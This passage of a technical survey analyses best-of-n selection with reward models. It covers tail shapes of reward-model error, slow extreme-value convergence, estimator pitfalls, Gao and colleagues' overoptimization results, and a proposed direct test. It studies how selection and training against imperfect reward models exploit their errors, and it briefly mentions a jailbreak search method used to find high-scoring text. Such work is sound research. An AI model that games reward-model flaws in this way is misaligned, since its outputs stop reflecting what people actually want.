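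Differently worded candidates can also repeat the same idea. *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (2026) tests a language model as a reviewer of scientific papers. Of 5,120 independently generated criticisms of ten papers, 1,265 matched one of 178 target issues. Only 656 of those 1,265 were distinct in meaning, and together they covered 80 of the issues. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), the number of distinct answers from Qwen3-8B levelled off as the number of samples rose from 1 to 200, though more slowly when the model reasoned in a randomly chosen language each time.

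If near-identical outputs share reward-model errors as well as quality, the number of different ideas among the samples matters more than n. Very good answers and very large errors are then both rarer than the theorems predict for n samples, so it takes a larger n for heavy-tailed error to do harm or for light-tailed error to allow gains.

### Candidates that depend on each other

Developers can avoid repetition by making each candidate depend on earlier ones. In *More Than Mimicking Reviewers*, a second procedure rejected criticisms close to ones already accepted, and listed the accepted ones in the prompt as forbidden. It covered 140 of the 178 issues with the same number of retained criticisms, although a smaller share of those criticisms matched any issue (20% instead of 25%). It also used about five times as many tokens. Troshin and Fokkens (2025) found in *Asking a Language Model for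 Diverse Responses* that a model gives more varied responses of similar quality when it lists several at once, or when it sees the earlier ones before writing the next.

These methods increase the number of different candidates, but they also change the distribution the candidates come from. A model that must avoid its usual answers produces more unusual ones. Some may be excellent, and others may be text that a reward model scores very inaccurately. Neither theorem shows which effect is larger, because a tail measured on ordinary samples need not match the tail of the new candidates.

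*Ladders in Chaos* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) compared independent translations with a series in which the model was repeatedly asked to translate again for a better version. For each source text, a learned quality metric picked the best of up to 30 translations but was not used to generate them. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B with 30 translations, averaged over six languages and judged by two other metrics.

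| Candidates | COMET (higher is better) | MetricX-24 with reference (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 83.47 | 3.01 |
| Revised, with all earlier versions in view | 83.28 | 2.69 |
| Revised, with only the first and latest versions in view | 83.72 | 2.56 |

Human annotators found the translations selected from the revised series more fluent but less accurate than those selected from independent samples. Wu and colleagues suggest that the source text loses influence as the series gets longer. The distributions of quality and error change from one candidate to the next, so the limit theorems have no single tail to apply to. In later rounds the model also began to repeat its earlier versions, and limiting its context reduced the repetition.

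Scores can also affect how many candidates are drawn. In Jacobson and colleagues' method, whether to draw a second batch depends on the best score in the first batch and how long that batch took. The theory needs little change here, because every candidate is still an independent draw, so a winner with a given score has the same expected quality as in ordinary best-of-n. Only the distribution of winning scores is different. With heavy-tailed error, one badly overrated answer can end the search early.

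The theory needs much larger changes when a method uses scores to rewrite the candidates. Best-of-n can raise the probability of any output at most n-fold, but a search guided by the scores has no such limit. Kwa and colleagues' search took 1,000 steps to find its text, which had a probability of about 10^−582. The best of 1,000 independent draws would return that text with a probability of at most about 10^−579. Guided revision can therefore reach errors that ordinary sampling would almost never encounter, so a benign result for best-of-n is weak evidence that guided revision is safe.

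### How slowly normal maxima approach their limit

Yano and colleagues use the extreme-value theorem to predict accuracy at finite n, although Theorems 5 and 6 don't rely on it. For normal scores, the Gumbel approximation in these predictions improves extremely slowly as n grows.

Lei, Ma and Tian (2025), in *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes*, calculate the error for the usual shift and scale. The largest difference between the true probabilities and the Gumbel probabilities is approximately

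(log log n)² / (16e · log n)

for very large n. They also cite a result by Hall from 1979, which established that no choice of shift and scale makes the error shrink faster than 1/log n. To halve 1/log n, one has to square the number of candidates.

At practical sample sizes, the error is larger than this formula suggests. For 1,000 standard normal scores, the Gumbel limit gives a 37% chance that the highest is below 3.12, while the true chance is 40%. For a million scores, at the point where the limit also gives 37%, the true chance is still 39%.

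According to *The PORTSEA (Portuguese School of Extremes and Applications)* (2024), Fisher and Tippett noticed the slow convergence in their original work on extremes and found that a Weibull limit with a finite ceiling fits normal maxima better than the Gumbel. *Penultimate Analysis of the Conditional Multivariate Extremes Tail Model* (2019) gives the best-fitting shape as about −1/(2 log n), which is −0.18 for 16 draws and −0.07 for 1,000. Using this shape reduces the error to the order of 1/(log n)². Someone who fits an extreme-value distribution to the winning scores of many small pools could therefore wrongly conclude that normally distributed scores have a ceiling.

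The maxima of other light-tailed distributions can converge as slowly. For tails of the form e^(−(x/C)^w), *Metastatistics of Extreme Values and its Application in Hydrology* (2012) states that even a million draws may not be enough for the Gumbel limit to hold. The exception is w = 1, the exponential distribution, whose maxima converge very quickly.

Yano and colleagues found that the approximation for normal scores was off by about 3–4% on average at 32 candidates, so their stopping rule never stops before that point. Slow convergence affects forecasts of improvement and decline equally. It doesn't change the eventual winner, but it makes the predicted speed and turning point less reliable. Iyengar's exact formula for accuracy avoids this problem when the score distributions are known, because it holds for every n.

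## What measurements of reward models show

Researchers need to know the true quality of many outputs to measure how heavy the error's tail is. True quality is harder to obtain than reward-model scores, so the first measurements used scores alone.

### Two reward models in 2024

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. Both scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 shorter sequences written by a Llama chat model, each beginning with five random tokens.

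They compared the scores with known distributions on quantile plots. These plots show the sorted scores against the values that, say, an exponential distribution would give, so the points fall along a straight line if the distribution fits well. If the scores have a heavier tail, the points curve upward at the high end, and if they have a lighter one, the points curve downward.

| Reward model | Text | Upper tail of the scores |
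| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAssistant | Random tokens | Approximately normal |
| Starling | Random tokens | Heavier than normal, with one outlier |
| Starling | Written by Llama | Approximately normal |

Only the result in the middle row is ambiguous, and it is for text that a language model would almost never write. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails.

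Random samples rarely include the most extreme scores, so they also searched for high-scoring text using a method other researchers had developed to break models' safety training. The texts it found were extremely improbable and had only modest scores. For the same KL divergence, a model could raise its average score far more by favouring ordinary outputs with high scores than by producing these texts. The search covered a tiny fraction of all possible texts, so it can't rule out a heavy tail among the rest.

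### The Hill estimator

Besides the plots, Kwa and colleagues used the Hill estimator, the standard formula for the shape of a power-law tail. It takes the k highest scores and averages how far their logarithms exceed that of the next score below:

H = (1/k) · Σ log( U₍ᵢ₎ / U₍ₖ₊₁₎ ), summed over i = 1 to k,

where U₍₁₎ is the highest score. If scores above some level follow a power law with exponent a, each of these logarithms averages 1/a, so H estimates the extreme-value shape. For Starling on random tokens, H was about 0.20 at the higher scores, which would mean an exponent of 5. For Starling on Llama's text, it never settled on a value.

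The first difficulty is choosing k. A small k makes the estimate noisy, and a large k brings in scores from the ordinary part of the distribution, which don't follow a power law. *Bias-corrected empirical likelihood-based inference for the tail index under heavy-tailed models* (2026) illustrates this with 500 draws from Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. The correct shape is 0.20, but someone who didn't know that would struggle to find a range of k where the estimates are stable. The statistician Sidney Resnick calls such cases "Hill horror plots".

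The second difficulty is that H is always positive when the scores are positive, so it can't return 0, the correct value for a normal distribution. *SHIFT* (2026) notes that the estimator returns a number even if the tail has an upper limit, and reports exponents of about 9 to 10 on simulated data with such a limit. The next table gives the value that H would approach in a very large sample.

| Scores | Correct shape | H from the top 5% | H from the top 1% |
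| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Standard normal | 0 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Standard normal, minus 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Standard normal, plus 5 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

An estimate of 0.20 is therefore compatible with either a normal distribution or a power law. Raising the threshold distinguishes them, because H keeps falling towards 0 for normal scores but levels off at 0.20 for Student's t.

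The last two rows are a particular problem for reward models. H depends on ratios, so adding a constant to every score changes it, even though the zero of a reward model's scale is arbitrary. Hsu and colleagues avoid this in Best-of-Tails by measuring distances from a fixed maximum.

### Shape estimates for toxicity scores

Another method fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which scores exceed a high threshold. Its shape estimate doesn't change when a constant is added to all the scores, and it can be zero or negative. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) tested the method on scores from Detoxify, a classifier that gives the probability that a text is toxic. These scores aren't reward-model errors, but the statistical problems are the same.

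Four language models each completed 30,000 prompts. Zhou estimated the shape first on the probabilities and then on their log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)).

| Language model | Shape on probabilities, top 5% | Shape on log-odds, top 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | −0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | −0.10 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.21 | −0.18 |

The estimates in the first column would indicate extremely heavy tails, while those in the second indicate light ones. Zhou traces the false reading to the ceiling on probabilities, where many toxic completions pile up. For Mistral-Nemo, raising the threshold to the top 1% changed the estimate on probabilities from 1.21 to −1.01. The false reading also arises partly because a small probability is nearly equal to the exponential of its log-odds, so an exponential tail on the log-odds scale looks like a power law on the probability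 scale until it nears the ceiling.

Small samples caused a separate error. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to Qwen's inputs seemed to raise the shape by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. The pilot had only 100 scores above the threshold, yet the generalised Pareto distribution had passed a test of fit. To detect a difference Δ between two shapes near 0 with 80% probability, each sample needs at least

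2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

scores above the threshold. For Δ = 0.10 that is about 1,570, or roughly 31,400 responses if the threshold is the top 5%. By the same formula, the 10,000 responses per problem that Yano and colleagues used could only reveal differences of about 0.18 between two problems.

The choice of threshold also matters. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, two of the models appeared to differ by 0.14, enough to count as a finding, but the result did not hold at the neighbouring thresholds.

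Zhou points out that Kwa and colleagues used raw reward scores, which have no such ceiling, and considers their light-tailed result consistent with the log-odds figures. But Kwa and colleagues did not fit a generalised Pareto distribution or check whether its shape was stable across thresholds.

### Prompts with different spreads

A sample of tens of thousands of responses usually comes from many prompts, and combining their scores can create a heavy tail that the scores for any single prompt don't have. Suppose the scores for every prompt are normal with mean 0, but their standard deviation is 1 on 90% of prompts and 3 on the rest. The combined scores have a standard deviation of about 1.34, and the next table compares their upper tail with that of a normal distribution.

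| Standard deviations above the mean | Combined scores | Normal distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 740 |
| 5 | 1 in 790 | 1 in 3.5 million |

If the spread varies across prompts in a suitable way, the combined scores follow Student's t distribution exactly, and any estimator would correctly indicate a power law.

Best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, so this tail doesn't affect it. If the error is independent and normal, selection improves quality on every prompt, even when the error's spread differs between prompts. Neyman's trial example is different because the noisy and precise measurements compete with each other. A reward model's error has a heavy tail that matters for best-of-n if its spread varies among the candidates for one prompt.

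The obvious remedy, subtracting each prompt's average score and dividing by its standard deviation, makes scores from small pools look light-tailed whatever their true distribution. An outlier also inflates the standard deviation, so among 16 scores, none can be more than 3.75 sample standard deviations above the average, however extreme it is.

Combining prompts can hide a heavy tail only if few prompts have one. If 10% of prompts had heavy-tailed scores, the combined scores would have a tail at least a tenth as high as the tail for those prompts. The light tail of Starling's scores on Llama's text is some evidence that most prompts have light-tailed scores, but little evidence about a few unusual prompts, since each opening contributed only one sequence.

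### From light-tailed scores to light-tailed error

Kwa and colleagues write that light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed error but don't imply it. If error and quality are independent, the implication does hold. Let m be the median of quality. At least half of all answers have quality m or better, and such an answer scores above t whenever its error exceeds t − m. So

P(U > t) ≥ ½ · P(X > t − m),

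and a heavy upper tail in the error would appear in the scores.

Without independence, the error can have a heavy upper tail that the scores lack. The error is U − V, so it can exceed 2x only if the score is above x or the quality is below −x:

P(X > 2x) ≤ P(U > x) + P(V < −x).

If the scores have a light tail, the error's heavy tail must come from the second term. This would require disastrously bad answers that still get unremarkable scores. For example, a reward model might score a command that deletes a customer's database like any other command. Kwa and colleagues consider such a cancellation unusual. These errors would also harm best-of-n less than their size suggests, because the answers don't get the highest scores.

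The assumption that a light-tailed error is enough for selection to work is more uncertain than the inference from scores to error. A light-tailed error can still ruin selection if it depends on quality, and this dependence can't be determined from scores alone.

### Quality that rises and then falls

An earlier experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), did measure quality. The researchers treated the scores of a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true measure of quality. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs and then used those models to select responses.

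They described the gain in gold score from best-of-n by

R(d) = d · (α − β·d), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d is the square root of the usual formula for the KL divergence from the reference model. It is 1.4 for 16 candidates, 1.9 for 100, 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their reward formula using data with up to 1,000 candidates and found that it still fitted well when they tested it with up to 60,000.

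If β were zero, the gain would be proportional to d, which grows almost exactly like the expected maximum of n normal draws. Independent, normal error would produce this steady improvement, and the β term describes the departure from it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. If the peak comes at 16 candidates, the gain returns to zero at about 4,000 candidates, and if the peak comes at 100, it returns to zero at about 5 million.

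Larger reward models had a smaller β and reached better gold scores. More training data also helped, but reward models of every size were hardly better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Four times as much new data improved the results, but repeating the same data four times did not. When Gao and colleagues replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter reference model with one of 6 billion parameters, selection improved gold scores less, but the peak came at almost the same n.

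Results for individual prompts are less regular than the average. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", for which a reward model with 12 million parameters selected the responses.

| Candidates | Selected answer | Score | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
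| 3,000 and 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The selected answer was wrong with 30 or more candidates, although its score hardly changed beyond 100. The gold model also gave the pothole a higher score than the sponge, so it is a doubtful standard for this riddle. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the mismatch between the gold labels and what people actually want.

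### Why quality fell

Theorem 6 rules out a lasting decline in quality if error is light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues offer two kinds of explanation for the conflict between Gao and colleagues' results and their own. They favour the explanation that error depends on quality. The other is that their measurements missed a heavy tail, either because the open reward models had one that their search didn't find or because OpenAI's reward models had one and the open models didn't.

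Gao and colleagues had also suspected that the error depends on quality. They proved that expected quality rises with the score if quality is normally distributed and the error is independent of it and either normal or confined to a very narrow range. Those conditions therefore can't explain the decline, which they expected to come from selecting outputs unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to prefer ever longer ones, even at lengths where more text no longer helps. In best-of-n the candidates still come from the reference model, but outputs like the top few in 10,000 rarely appear in the comparisons used to train the reward model.

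Their winning scores provide some evidence against a heavy tail in OpenAI's models. Averaged over prompts, the winning score grew roughly in proportion to d, or slightly more slowly. From 16 to 60,000 candidates, d grows by a factor of 2.3, while the winning score's lead over the average grows by a factor of 2.4 for normal scores, 4.4 for exponential scores and more than 80 for a power law with exponent 2. Normal scores would therefore produce growth roughly linear in d. The pooling problem doesn't affect this check, because each winning answer is compared only with other answers to the same prompt.

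The fitted curve also falls below zero for large n, which independent error can't cause, but for most reward models that part of the curve is an extrapolation. Overall, dependent error explains the decline better, but Gao and colleagues' data don't show which features of the responses caused it.

### Newer measurements of quality

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. The largest gain in gold score across all values of n rose very slowly with the number of comparisons M. The formula a + b·√(log M) explained 97–99% of the variation when the labels had no noise, but for the smallest reward model a + b·log M did almost as well.

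Their theory explains slow growth without a heavy tail. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. If a share p of these are relevant to a given prompt, the data can identify good answers among only about 2pM responses. The expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most about √(2 log(2pM)) standard deviations above the mean. Stronger selection than the data support adds nothing, because the reward model has no information about the other responses.

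Aouad and colleagues also plotted the gold scores within four individual prompts, using all 8,192 responses to each. The scores weren't normally distributed, and the longer tail was on the low side for all four prompts. The most lopsided set had an excess kurtosis of 1.19. Excess kurtosis measures how much a distribution produces outliers. It is 0 for a normal distribution, 1.2 for the logistic distribution, whose tails are exponential, and 6 for Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom. A very heavy lower tail of quality could hide a heavy-tailed error behind light-tailed scores, but these prompts show no sign of one, though four is a small sample.

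Tasks with checkable answers don't need a gold model. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five such tasks, comparing the accuracy of the four responses each model ranked highest out of 32 with average accuracy. The top four were less accurate than average in six of the 65 combinations, all on MBPP+, a test of short Python programs. The next table lists four of the six.

| Reward model | Best number of candidates | Accuracy lost from there to 32 |
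| --- | --- | --- |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 points |

With the last three reward models, best-of-32 selection did worse than picking an answer at random, so the error must depend on answer quality. Starling-7B appears to be the same reward model whose scores on Llama's text looked light-tailed in 2024. Large size didn't prevent poor selection either, since the Nemotron model has 340 billion parameters.

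Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 500 competition-mathematics problems. The 1% of answers that a reward model from the Tulu 3 series scored highest were 5.4 points more accurate than average. When the reward model saw the answers without the questions, its top 1% were 3.1 points less accurate than average. Best-of-n accuracy also peaked at 4 candidates instead of 64, and had fallen 6 points from that peak by 256. Replacing the missing question with a placeholder largely removed the decline, so the question's absence wasn't the whole cause, and the change in the conversation's format may have mattered more.

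Results at larger n are mixed. In Yano and colleagues' data, accuracy improved slowly in some settings, and levelled off or declined in others.

Zhang and colleagues report that scores from common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a language model under a KL penalty to exploit a reward model, the scores of its outputs had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. A light tail in the scores of a reference model's outputs therefore doesn't guarantee a light tail after training against the reward model.

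### A direct test

None of this requires estimating the shape of a tail. Whether the top score is informative is a question about the quality of top-scoring outputs, and a researcher can measure that as follows:

1. Choose the largest number of candidates of interest, N, and generate and score N responses to each prompt.
2. From each pool, take the top-scoring response and one response at random.
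3. Have both judged by someone who knows neither their scores nor which is which.
4. Average the difference in quality over all prompts.

The result is an unbiased estimate of what best-of-N gains over a random draw, and it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Judging responses at other ranks in the same pools would also give the results for smaller n, by the quantile formula.

A positive difference means the score is still useful at N, while a negative one rules out independent error. A difference near zero could come from heavy-tailed error or from dependence that happens to cancel the gain. Comparing the whole range of quality can help distinguish the two. Under Theorem 5, the winners should include the same mix of good and bad answers as random responses, whereas winners that exploit one flaw would probably resemble each other.

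The number of prompts needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For right-or-wrong answers, the variance of the difference is at most about 0.5, as long as winners don't tend to be less accurate on prompts where random answers are more accurate. Detecting a difference Δ with 80% probability then takes about (1.96 + 0.84)² · 0.5 / Δ² prompts.

| Difference in accuracy | Prompts | Judgements | Responses to generate, N = 1,000 |
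| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 390 | 780 | 390,000 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 3,140 | 1.6 million |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 19,600 | 9.8 million |

Most of the work is generating and scoring responses, which a computer can do. Judging several random responses per prompt can reduce the number of prompts needed by up to about half. Even with 1,570 prompts, a measured difference of zero would have a margin of error of 3.5 points, so a small gain or loss would still be possible.

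An average over prompts can also hide prompts where selection fails. To study a single prompt, a researcher could generate 10,000 responses, then judge the 100 that the reward model scores highest and another 100 chosen at random. That is enough to detect a difference of about 20 points between the two groups. The top 100 are the top 1%, roughly the part of the ranking that determines the result of best-of-100.

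The judge's mistakes do little harm if they are unrelated to the reward model's. They add noise, but the judge doesn't choose the winners, so the winner's curse doesn't inflate its scores. Shared mistakes are more serious. If an answer won because the reward model overrated it, a similar judge may overrate it too. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models' scores may be substantially correlated. Thorough unit tests, a proof checker or an expert with enough time would therefore be better judges than a second reward model trained on similar preferences.
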